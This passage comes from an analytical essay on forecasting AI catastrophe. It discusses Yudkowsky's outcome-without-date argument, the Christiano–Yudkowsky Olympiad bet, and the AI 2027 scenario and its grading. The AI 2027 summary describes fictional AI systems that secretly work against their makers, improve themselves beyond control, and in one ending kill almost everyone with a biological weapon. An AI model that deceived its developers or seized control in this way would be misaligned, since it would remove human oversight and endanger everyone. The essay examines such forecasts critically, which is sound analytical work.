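| 6% | 2% | 75% | 8 | 42% |
| 3% | 3% | 50% | 11 | 23% |
| 3% | 12% | 20% | 4 | 16% |

Doubling the annual chances of catastrophe and of a safe exit, from 3% and 1% to 6% and 2%, roughly halves the wait but leaves the chance of eventual catastrophe at 75%. Someone who knew that catastrophe was three times as likely as a safe exit in any given year, but didn't know how likely either was, could be 75% confident of catastrophe without knowing whether to expect it in eight years or 173. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a person can have a justified view about the outcome without having one about the date.

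In the model, someone who predicts the outcome without its date has to know how *c* compares with *h*. With *h* at 3%, raising *c* from 1% to 3% lowers the chance of ending in catastrophe from 75% to 50%, but barely changes the chance of catastrophe within ten years. Two people could therefore give nearly the same chance of catastrophe within ten years and still disagree about the eventual outcome.

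The phrase "sooner or later" makes it easy to overlook *c*. If *c* is zero, any *h* above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually, even if the average wait is 10,000 years. Ice in hot water is a good example because it has no safe exit. If somebody might put the glass in the freezer first, we would have to ask how likely that was. The book's title begins "If anyone builds it", which rules out one exit, a lasting ban. The other exit is that people build superintelligence safely, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is very unlikely.

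They need evidence for that. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports that the book's one easy call is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Lawfare objects that the danger of extinction depends on three questions the book doesn't settle: how hard it is to give AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. All three affect the ratio of *h* to *c*. Yudkowsky argued against Moravec that most forecasts fail because the answer depends on several facts, and ignorance of any one can ruin the reasoning. A critic can make the same argument against Yudkowsky's forecast.

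His best reply is probably the lottery analogy. If very few of the goals an AI might have would leave room for people, our ignorance about which goals it will have is a reason to think a bad outcome more likely, just as ignorance about the winning numbers is a reason to be confident that a given ticket will lose. But a lottery machine draws numbers at random, whereas developers train AI systems towards behaviour they want. Barnett and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether training improves the odds a lot or hardly at all, and we can't settle that with the analogy.

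Predicting the outcome without the date also works only if the ratio of *h* to *c* stays the same over time. Suppose *h* is always 3%, and *c* is 1% for 20 years until safety research raises it to 9%. The chance of ending in catastrophe is then about 53%. If faster AI progress doubles all these chances but the research still takes 20 years, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 66%, because more of the danger comes before the research is finished. Anyone who thinks humanity needs time to prepare therefore has to consider the date when predicting the outcome.

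### What the middle should look like

The most common objection to predicting an outcome without its date is that errors usually grow the further ahead one predicts. A forecaster who is slightly wrong about next year's spending on AI will probably be more wrong about the year after, since the second forecast builds on the first. Melting ice is an exception because the glass ends up the same whichever corner melts first. Yudkowsky accepts the general rule and says people are bad at predicting anything new more than two or three years ahead. He also says that anyone who claims an exception has "a significant burden of prior skepticism to overcome", but he thinks he has met that burden.

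Barnett demands predictions about the years before the catastrophe. The equivalent is easy to provide for an ice cube in water, because the theory that predicts the cube will melt also predicts that the water will cool and the cube will shrink, and we can check both after two minutes. Yudkowsky asks for this kind of evidence from people who give dates. He says that anyone whose model is good enough to produce the number 2050 should be able to make some bold predictions about the next few years. In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy's representative asks whether he owes the same, since he must have at least an implicit median too. Yudkowsky answers that he has never tried to force himself to name a median year, and that nobody should expect intuitions about timing to be very good.

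That's a fair answer about dates, but it doesn't address the outcome, about which he is far more confident than Cotra was about 2050. Barnett's demand therefore still applies.

Yudkowsky does make one nearer-term guess in the dialogue. He "mostly" suspected that if developers scaled up GPT-3's exact design, it would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3's level. Astral Codex Ten reports that the trends linking computing power to performance have mostly held, which counts somewhat against his guess. But developers have also added other methods, such as letting models compute for longer before they answer, so this wasn't quite the test he described.

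The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pushed hardest for nearer-term predictions. He offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology, and suggested scores on AI tests, the spread of self-driving cars and total investment in AI. Christiano expects AI to transform the world through fast but fairly continuous growth, and he thought Yudkowsky overestimated how often trends break. He argued that if Yudkowsky's view of AI progress was better, Yudkowsky should be able to win some money by betting on it.

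Yudkowsky answered that his picture and Christiano's differ mainly at the end. In his, business goes on as usual until the world abruptly starts to end, while in Christiano's, things grow smoothly until the growth itself ends the world. Until then, both would extrapolate the same straight-line trends. Christiano replied that if they really agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky shouldn't say afterwards that the world had looked just as he'd said it would.

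Christiano's reply follows from how evidence works. If two theories give every event before the end the same probability, nothing that happens before the end can favour either one. Yudkowsky can then say that calm years don't count against him, but he can't also count surprising years in his favour. He did so when he claimed that AlphaGo and GPT-3 had surprised believers in gradual progress.

### The Olympiad odds

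After a long search, Christiano and Yudkowsky found one question on which they clearly differed. It was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students in which a gold medal requires solving most of six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold under the usual time limits. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, with a fixed rule determining which problem that was. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for gold, and Christiano treated this as exactly 16% after Yudkowsky didn't revise it.

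The terms weren't perfectly clear. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, which would have allowed an AI built months after that year's contest. In a comment on a prediction market about the same question, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped to use the stricter version.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to the company's description quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). Google DeepMind announced its own gold the following Monday, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. One reader of Christiano's post at first doubted that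 OpenAI's result met the terms, but the market resolved "yes" and another reader reported that Christiano had confirmed it.

Yudkowsky won, but not by much. He had given an AI winning gold twice the probability Christiano did, so an observer who began with equal confidence in both should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one on this question. If no AI had won gold, the same observer should have favoured Christiano by only 1.1 to one. Both men thought gold was unlikely, and their Brier scores (0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano) were worse than the 0.25 of someone who had said 50%. Superforecasters did worse still, since they had given gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance.

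It's also unclear whose theory the result supports. A reader of Christiano's post who took Yudkowsky's side believed that most people working in deep learning would also have put the probability above 16%, so someone could have won the bet without sharing any of Yudkowsky's views about superintelligence. Christiano called the question mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff, in which AI rapidly outgrows human control, from 30% to 50%. The first change is about dates, and neither is directly about whether AI would spare anyone. In the model above, faster progress can double *h* and *c* together. By the time the market resolved, one reader had lost track of which beliefs the bet was meant to test.

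### Yudkowsky's record

People who can't check a claim about the end of the world often look at the record of the person making it. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) complained that Yudkowsky talked as if he forecast better than Metaculus users without a scored record to show it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead AI Futures Project, replied that the post exaggerated. He thought Yudkowsky would claim to reason better in general, but not to have a better forecasting record. Jotto999 then changed "claimed" to "implied".

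Much of the argument concerned Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a small group could build an AI that quickly took over the world. Zack Davis noted in reply to Jotto999 that Hanson had expected AI to use CYC, a hand-built database of common sense, well before it could use random human writing. The opposite has since happened with language models. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had been more accurate than Hanson about how far AI would progress and about the value of general methods. But he thought nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less likely than in 2008, because leading projects now cost billions of dollars.

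Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had perhaps 30 people when it released GPT-2, and that he expected teams of about ten to keep pushing the field forward. Ten months later, Davis counted about 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view. His prediction was a small example of the checkable expectations the debate had lacked. Davis had already warned that deciding afterwards whose views look "less surprised" by events leaves too much room for rationalisation to count as a track record.

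The researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's record more critically on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. He argued that Yudkowsky had held some dramatic and overconfident belief about technology at each stage of his career. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within about a decade, and he spent years on that danger. Garfinkel found this strikingly similar to what Yudkowsky now says about AI. Yudkowsky quotes a forecast he made in 1999, at age 19, that the most realistic date for AI to transcend humanity was 2020 and that a nanotechnology war would come before 2015. He calls the forecast plainly wrong but denies that his early mistakes show that nobody can do better.

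After reading the replies, Garfinkel conceded that he had chosen his examples because they came to mind and hadn't weighed them properly against Yudkowsky's successes. He still thought the examples suggested that Yudkowsky had a bias towards drama and overconfidence.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the main defence of Yudkowsky. He wrote that working on new questions leads to a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided making big claims. He thought readers should look to Yudkowsky for important ideas and worry less about his exact probabilities. Garfinkel answered that being original and being well calibrated are different virtues, and that most people in the community already took AI seriously and now needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%.

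Rohin Shah explained why the probability that AI kills everyone matters. If it is 99.99%, a figure he had heard second-hand attributed to Yudkowsky, then preventing extinction from a pandemic helps in only one future in 10,000, compared with more than half if the probability is below 50%.

Yudkowsky now says that dates are hard calls, so his own failed dates, if anything, support his position. His early belief about nanotechnology is a bigger problem for it, because that was also a confident claim about a technology's outcome. His best success was seeing early that powerful AI would come, and very little in his record tests his judgement of what happens afterwards.

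### Whether "too late" implies a date

Yudkowsky's critics also argue that he has implicitly taken a position on dates. He has spent years attacking the 2050s median in Cotra's report, and they say that nobody can call a date badly wrong without having another in mind.

Only one of Yudkowsky's two criticisms commits him to a view about timing. A person with no idea when AGI will arrive can consistently say "Your method can't tell us the date", but anyone who says "Your median is too late" puts more than half the probability before that year. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky first treats these as one criticism. Open Philanthropy's representative objects that a calculation can't both be uninformative and err in a known direction, and Yudkowsky admits "there's some justice to that". He then makes two separate claims, that the method tells us very little and that his own picture of AI suggests an earlier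 date. Pressed further, he says his behaviour seems to reveal a median "well before 2050".

Yudkowsky later wrote that he had been telling Cotra that neither of them knew, and that he had named a direction only because someone who rejects another person's median can fairly be asked which way it errs. A critic on LessWrong answered that he had still implied a date. The critic inferred a median between 2028 and 2030 from a tweet about children not living to see kindergarten and from Yudkowsky's offer to the economist Bryan Caplan of even odds on the world ending by 2030, which Astral Codex Ten describes as not totally serious. If AI capable of destroying humanity arrives after 2037, the critic argued, Yudkowsky's implied forecast will have done worse than Cotra's explicit one. Another critic complained that Yudkowsky was attacking people for making clear predictions without having published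 any himself. Habryka disagreed, since "well before 2050" is clear enough to be wrong, and read it as a median of about 2040, or 2045 at the latest. Another reader pointed out that Cotra had given about a 25% chance by 2040, so on Habryka's reading the two disagreed only over whether that chance was 25% or 50%. The arrival of transformative AI by 2040 would then favour Yudkowsky by a factor of two, the same as the Olympiad did, while its absence would favour Cotra by a factor of 1.5.

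## The case for treating a detailed scenario as a forecast

Yudkowsky left his critics to guess at his dates, but Daniel Kokotajlo writes down what he expects to happen and when. He tells a single story about the next few years, in order, with figures for things like company revenue, and asks readers to compare it with what happens. He doesn't expect the whole story to come true, but he still considers it a forecast. Many people who write stories about the future for a living would never call theirs forecasts.

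### Stories without odds

In the 1950s and 1960s, Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote scenarios about nuclear war. He described how a crisis might escalate, decision by decision, so that officials would think about choices they preferred to avoid. Such a scenario is useful if it exposes a decision nobody has prepared for, even if its events are unlikely.

In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack's team at the oil company Shell showed managers a scenario in which oil-exporting countries held back supply and the price jumped. When the price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, Shell's managers had at least thought about what they would do. Wack argued in the Harvard Business Review in 1985 that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually about right, so managers learn to rely on them. They then fail when the world changes, which is when managers need them most. Shell's planners generally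 gave no odds for their scenarios, since a manager who hears that one future is the most likely tends to plan only for that one.

Scenario planners still can't avoid judging what is likely. Wack looked for events that were already bound to happen. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, people downstream can forecast a flood within days. Planners also need a rough judgement of probability to choose their scenarios, which is presumably why they would include an oil embargo and leave out a meteorite strike.

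### Odds for the climate panel's scenarios

In 2000 the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. Some described a world that keeps burning fossil fuels heavily, and others described a quick move to clean technology. The panel called them equally sound and gave none a probability. Its next assessment used them to project warming of between 1.4 and 5.8°C by 2100.

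Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in Nature in May 2001. Officials deciding how much to spend on cutting emissions need to know whether warming of 5.8°C is a serious possibility or a remote one. If the experts refuse to say, he argued, people who know less will make up their own odds. Some will treat every scenario as equally likely, but Schneider showed that the apparent chance of dangerous warming then depends on which scenarios and climate models they combine.

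Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to write the scenarios, defended the panel's refusal that July. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments, and nobody can rerun the 21st century. They added that the parts of a scenario depend on one another. Low birth rates seldom go with high infant mortality, for example, so an analyst can't give each part its own odds and combine them as if they were independent. They also feared that Schneider's approach would replace acknowledged uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

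The point about repeated experiments fails if a probability can express a degree of belief. The point about dependence is only a reason to use conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith did with his premises. The fear of spurious expertise is more serious, though the experts could have published their disagreements along with their odds. Supporters of Grübler and Nakicenovic can also argue that emissions depend on what officials do after reading the report, so the odds would partly be odds on the readers' own decisions.

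Later events support Schneider's worry about how readers treat scenarios that come without probabilities. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in Nature that many people had presented the highest of a newer set of emissions pathways as "business as usual". Its designers had meant it as a high-end case, and it was becoming steadily less plausible.

### Writing one best guess

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say which future they think is likely. They complain that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and say their goal is "predictive accuracy". In their story, AI systems at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, get steadily better at programming until, in early 2027, they can do nearly all of the company's programming. China steals OpenBrain's best model. AI systems then take over AI research and improve themselves so fast that they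 are superintelligent by the end of the year. Some evidence suggests that they are secretly working against their makers, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee decides not to slow down, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, it decides to slow down, and people keep control.

The authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, from mid-2025 to the ending, then scrapped it and started again. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says he wrote the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The team also ran role-playing exercises with hundreds of people, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, and hundreds of people reviewed the text. Scott Alexander then rewrote it to make it more engaging.

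Lifland and his coauthors are more confident in some parts of the scenario than in others. He says they tried to choose the most likely course for the most important things, such as the speed of progress and whether AI systems turn against people, and then had to fill in details they knew were unlikely. For example, they had to give the AIs a particular set of goals, and he thinks they put the probability of the set they chose at perhaps 10% or 20%.

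AI Futures Project is also much less sure about the later parts of *AI 2027*. Its role-playing exercise begins in the scenario's April 2027 because, it explains, that is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". From there, different groups of players have ended up with obedient superintelligence, an invasion of Taiwan and, in a few cases, a third world war. *AI 2027* is therefore a forecast in a fairly strong sense up to April 2027, and after that it is more like the scenario planning Wack did at Shell.

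In one ending of *AI 2027*, for example, nearly everyone dies, and a reader could wrongly conclude that its authors clearly expect a takeover to end in extinction. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of a hostile superintelligence killing all humans below 50%, because it could keep people alive using very few resources, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. They are much more confident that people would have lost control by that point in the story.

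### The likeliest year and the median

The authors' median dates for the explosion in AI capabilities were mostly later than 2027. On the day they published the story, Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They left the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought that was the most likely year, and because moving it would have been annoying (Lifland says it would have taken a lot of work). Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one in which things go faster than they would about four times out of five.

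The likeliest year, or mode, can easily be several years before the median. Suppose somebody gives these probabilities for the year in which AI overtakes people, with the rest of the probability on later years or never:

| Year | Chance that it happens that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year | Chance that year if it hasn't happened before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
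| 2028 | 13% | 28% | 15% |
| 2029 | 11% | 39% | 15% |
| 2030 | 9% | 48% | 15% |
| 2031 | 7% | 55% | 13% |

The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2031, because the cumulative probability first passes 50% during that year. From the start, this person thought there was an 85% chance that 2027 would pass without the event. If it does, she should say that 2028 is now the most likely year and move her median slightly later, probably to 2032. She would only be applying her original probabilities, though this can look like a doomsday preacher postponing the end of the world.

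If a forecaster says every year that the event has a 15% chance of happening in the next 12 months, and those forecasts are right, the chance of ten years passing without it is only about 20%. Critics can therefore still treat a long run of years without the event as some evidence against the forecaster.

Some readers felt misled by the title. Lifland concedes that it helped make people focus on the date more than the authors had expected, and that some were annoyed to find that 2027 wasn't the authors' median. Journalists added to the confusion by attributing Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo, who is better known.

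The complaint seems partly fair. Alexander's post gave the medians on the first day, so the authors didn't invent them later to excuse a failure. But far more people see a title than read a blog post about it, and the website's introduction called the story "our best guess". Many readers would take that to mean the authors thought 2027 more likely than not. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the introduction saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. It would have been better to state the probability of 2027, which they could have done in April.

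### A story that is almost certainly wrong

Even with the right year, a detailed story would probably go wrong somewhere else. Suppose it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or 11%, and *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps. Readers tend not to notice this, because detail makes a story easier to picture. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in 1983. Other forecasters considered a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and on average they gave the longer story a higher probability, although it can't happen unless the shorter one does.

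We can still learn a good deal from the 11% story, because it may be mostly right. Suppose for simplicity that its ten steps are independent. Its author should expect about eight to happen, with an 88% chance of at least seven. A rival who thinks each step only 40% likely should expect four, with a 5% chance of at least seven. If exactly seven happen, the story as a whole is false, but that result was nearly five times as likely under the author's probabilities as under the rival's. Real steps depend on one another, so seven correct steps may amount to only two or three independent pieces of evidence, but it would still be wrong to dismiss the story because three steps failed.

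Writing a scenario can also teach its writers something about their own views. Lifland and his colleagues tried to write a hopeful ending in which people slow AI down for a long time and use that time to make it safe. They couldn't find a version that seemed realistic, so they settled for one in which a pause of a few months happens to be enough. We can learn something specific about their world-model from this failure that we couldn't have learned from a p(doom), though it isn't strong evidence that a long slowdown is impossible.

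Choosing the most likely event at every step can leave out strange events that will probably happen at some point. Lifland gives the example of an author who thinks something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always writes down the most likely event will never include it, even though there is a 67% chance that it happens at least once over three years. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably contains too few strange events for this reason, although each one would have given critics something to mock.

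The same habit can make a story too fast. Suppose AI has to pass through three stages, and each takes one year with a probability of 40%, two years with 30%, or four years with 30%. A story that gives each stage its most likely length, one year, ends after three years. But the chance of finishing that quickly is only about 6%, and both the median and the most likely total are seven years. The authors say their mode was the most likely year for the outcome, which avoids this mistake, but anyone who writes a story period by period has to watch for it.

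Kokotajlo and Lifland say they hope the story will "rhyme with reality", which is a modest aim for a forecast and hard to score. The story has at least prompted other people to make more definite claims. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a critic who thought it "way off" published his own forecast because he realised he couldn't gloat at Christmas 2027 without one. He predicted that by the end of that year nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. The team had offered $2,500 for good alternative scenarios, but so few people wrote a good one that Lifland was disappointed.

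### The model behind the date

*AI 2027* includes a computer model of its timelines alongside the story. The model starts from METR's time horizon and estimates when AI will be able to do all the programming at an AI company. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examines it at length. titotal is a computational physicist who is "certainly no expert" on AI but could follow the model, which is about 300 lines of code.

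According to *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, much of the critique concerns the model's "superexponential" growth curve. On an exponential curve, the time horizon takes the same time to double each time. On a superexponential one, each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first takes five months and each later one takes 10% less. Then even infinitely many doublings take only

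5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over four years.

The answer therefore depends surprisingly little on how capable AI is now. Suppose AI has to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours.

| Time horizon today | Months to reach 167 hours, exponential | Months to reach 167 hours, superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 37 | 27 |
| One second | 96 | 43 |

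Making today's AI 3,600 times worse delays the result by almost five years on the exponential curve but by only 16 months on the superexponential curve. Choosing the superexponential curve therefore largely commits someone to an early date, whatever METR measures.

Lifland justifies the curve by arguing that if AI eventually does better than people at tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite, which steady exponential growth never reaches. He also thinks that going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks means learning many new skills, whereas a person who can carry out a 100-year project needs few new ones for a 500-year project. These are decent reasons to expect growth to speed up at some point, but they don't help much in estimating whether that happens in 2027 or 2050. Lifland told AXRP that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape may be the method's biggest limitation.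 He set it mainly from his own intuitions, giving some weight to past data.

Lifland accepts that titotal found real problems, and the team changed the model in response, but he rejects what he sees as titotal's dismissal of this kind of work in general. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also valued the critique but thought it sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. The team gave the superexponential curve a weight of 45% in the original model, and Lifland gives it 90% in the newer one, so the exchange didn't persuade him on the main point. By August 2026, though, the team was saying that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagree so much about the curve, and had added two other methods.

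titotal seems right that the original model gave little independent support to an early date. But the date in the story didn't come from the model, and readers who thought it did gave it too much credit. Lifland says that the team did the timelines work late, mainly to explain their reasoning. So the critique doesn't change the main basis for *AI 2027*, which was Kokotajlo's judgement that AI systems were already good at most things except long tasks, and that training could soon fix that.

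### Grading the story

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its AI 2027 scenario with what had happened in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes the method in four steps. The forecaster writes a detailed account of the future, waits, and then checks whether events are roughly following it or going in a different direction. If they are following it, the forecaster estimates how fast they are moving compared with the scenario, then speeds up or slows down the rest of the forecast to match.

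The results for some of the main predictions were these:

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June | by October |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

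The programming score had started at 72%, so it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted gain. AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 65% of the story's pace and found most of the descriptive predictions on track. Some of those predictions were easy to get right, and AI Futures Project admits that one passage, about how companies train their models, was already true when the story came out.

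The 65% depends a good deal on the averaging method. The predictions were averaged within categories first, because 7 of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

It also depends on what the authors now believe about the starting point. One of the slowest measures was how much AI speeds up research on AI software. When they wrote the story, METR hadn't yet published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without. The authors later decided that they had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, and that by late 2025 it had only just reached their original figure for the start of the year. Measured from that original figure, the speed-up shows almost no growth over the year, although it did grow. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them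 explained that the low grade mostly reflects this correction, not slow progress since.

METR's time horizon was even more awkward to grade, because the graph originally shared with the public contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a central path from the authors' model, but 66% of the pace of the line on that graph.

To convert a pace into a date, one divides the time that events take in the story by the pace. The story came out in April 2025, and its explosion in AI capabilities begins about 21 months later. At 65% of the story's pace, that takes 32 months, which puts it around December 2027, and the arrival of superintelligence moves to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. This procedure assumes that the story is right about everything except its speed. The four steps don't specify how far events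 may depart from the story before they count as going in a different direction, and the people who wrote the story make that judgment.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an independent review, was more favorable. It found that every prediction for August 2025 had more or less come true by the end of September and concluded that progress was "roughly one month behind". A month is a large delay so early in the scenario. Events that should have taken five months had taken six, a pace of about 83%, compared with the 65% figure.

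In the summer of 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the story again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the story's pace and used 75% to adjust its dates, which moved full automation of coding to the middle of 2027. Part of the rise from 65% may come from a change in what they graded. They dropped the mid-2025 test scores, including the poor result in the first row of the table, and the old predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace. They also recorded a clear miss in the section called "China Wakes Up", where the Chinese government merges its AI projects in mid-2026 and concentrates on acquiring computing power. They found no sign that this had happened. The worst numerical prediction was about how prominent AI would be in the public mind. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure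 it, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. They may be right, but the prediction should still count as a miss because they questioned the survey only after seeing the result.

A reader on LessWrong noticed a bigger gap in the first grading. Anyone can compare the story's revenue and test scores with real figures, but nobody can grade its most important claims, such as that an AI system is on our side, until something goes badly wrong.

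### The earlier story

Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post that described the next five years as a story. Introducing *AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that "he got it all right", then listed some errors. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict exports of AI chips to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The growth in AI propaganda that he predicted hadn't appeared. Alexander still thought the post could pass for a slightly garbled history of the years since, even though Kokotajlo wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

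That is impressive, but the grading was much looser. Alexander gave an overall impression, with no numerical score, and he was by then working with Kokotajlo on the sequel. We also know about the post partly because it did well, and other people may have published stories in 2021 that nobody now remembers. *AI 2027* is graded more strictly because it gave more numbers and published a spreadsheet of the results, including the bad ones. The grading is also harsher, because a pace multiplier counts a delay of a few months, while a reader forming an overall impression can excuse an event that happens three years early.

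In the two dated errors that Alexander identifies, AI and politics moved faster than Kokotajlo had expected, but in the early gradings of *AI 2027*, events moved more slowly than in the story. His record therefore doesn't show that he simply expects everything too soon.

### A disputed lead

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. On that one measure, they put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They were persuaded by a report described in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). For that report, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI.

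Less than three months earlier, even the boldest version of their model had given a speed-up of that size by November less than a 4% chance. All of them now think that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

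This is a large change to make mainly because of one report, especially one that outsiders can't check. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version as commercially sensitive, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said AI was speeding up the company's research but it was "hard to say exactly how much". The speed-up that AI gives to research had also been one of the story's worst results in the earlier gradings. It went from well behind to five months ahead in a single season, and at least part of that change is probably due to how it was measured.

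In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses different data and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He looked at how people inside OpenAI and Google use AI in their real work, which is messier than a test, and found that the tasks AI could complete reliably were far shorter than *AI 2027* had projected. At OpenAI, the gap had widened between June and October. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company hadn't released enough detail, whereas METR's report was only about Anthropic. They could both be right if Anthropic is ahead of the others, or if AI helps research a great deal but still can't do long pieces of it alone.

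In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought much of that shift should have happened months earlier for people who had been paying attention.

The authors have now taken a bigger risk than they did with the story. In April 2025, even Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that 2027 would pass without the explosion in AI capabilities that the story describes. If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the authors won't be able to say that 2027 was only their most likely year.

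## Whether accuracy on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones

By the end of 2027, readers will know much more about how accurate the short-range predictions in *AI 2027* were. Many will use that record to decide whether to believe its claims about human extinction. We often judge claims we can't check by the record of the person making them, as when we tend to believe a mechanic about the gearbox because she has been right about our brakes for years.

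A forecaster who has been right about next year may not be right about 2100. Supporters of dated, checkable statements need some carry-over, because without it a good record on checkable questions would be no evidence of accuracy on the questions that matter most. Scott Alexander uses skilled forecasters' results to defend giving probabilities to one-off events. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such results help in forecasting extinction, partly because someone can overstate rare dangers and still score well on everything else. Yudkowsky's position depends least on carry-over, because he thinks endpoints are easier to predict than the years leading up to them.

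### Why old forecasts teach so little

The obvious way to find out is to check how forecasts made decades ago turned out. Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy, which makes long-range forecasts about its own grants, and his main finding in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) was that he could learn very little from the attempt. He looked for studies that had scored large collections of old forecasts, and he commissioned the researchers behind an especially transparent study to do a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more.

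Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964 somebody predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how often a forecast has to be right to be reliable. Others were precise but hard to check. A forecast from 1967 put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but the researchers found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Marking precise forecasts right or wrong can also be misleading. In 1980 somebody predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000. The real figure was about 6.1 billion, so this good forecast would be marked wrong.

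Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Muehlhauser usually couldn't tell how difficult the predictions had been, because nobody had asked ordinary educated people the same questions at the time or worked out what a simple extension of the trend would have given. The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since nobody connected with even the best-known exercises seems to have gone back to check the results. Where one method did better than another, the studies weren't designed to show why.

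Neither believers in long-range forecasting nor sceptics can appeal to history as confidently as they often do, but this doesn't mean that long-range forecasting fails. Muehlhauser found that most arguments on the subject are collections of anecdotes, with believers listing old forecasts that look prescient and sceptics listing ones that failed badly.

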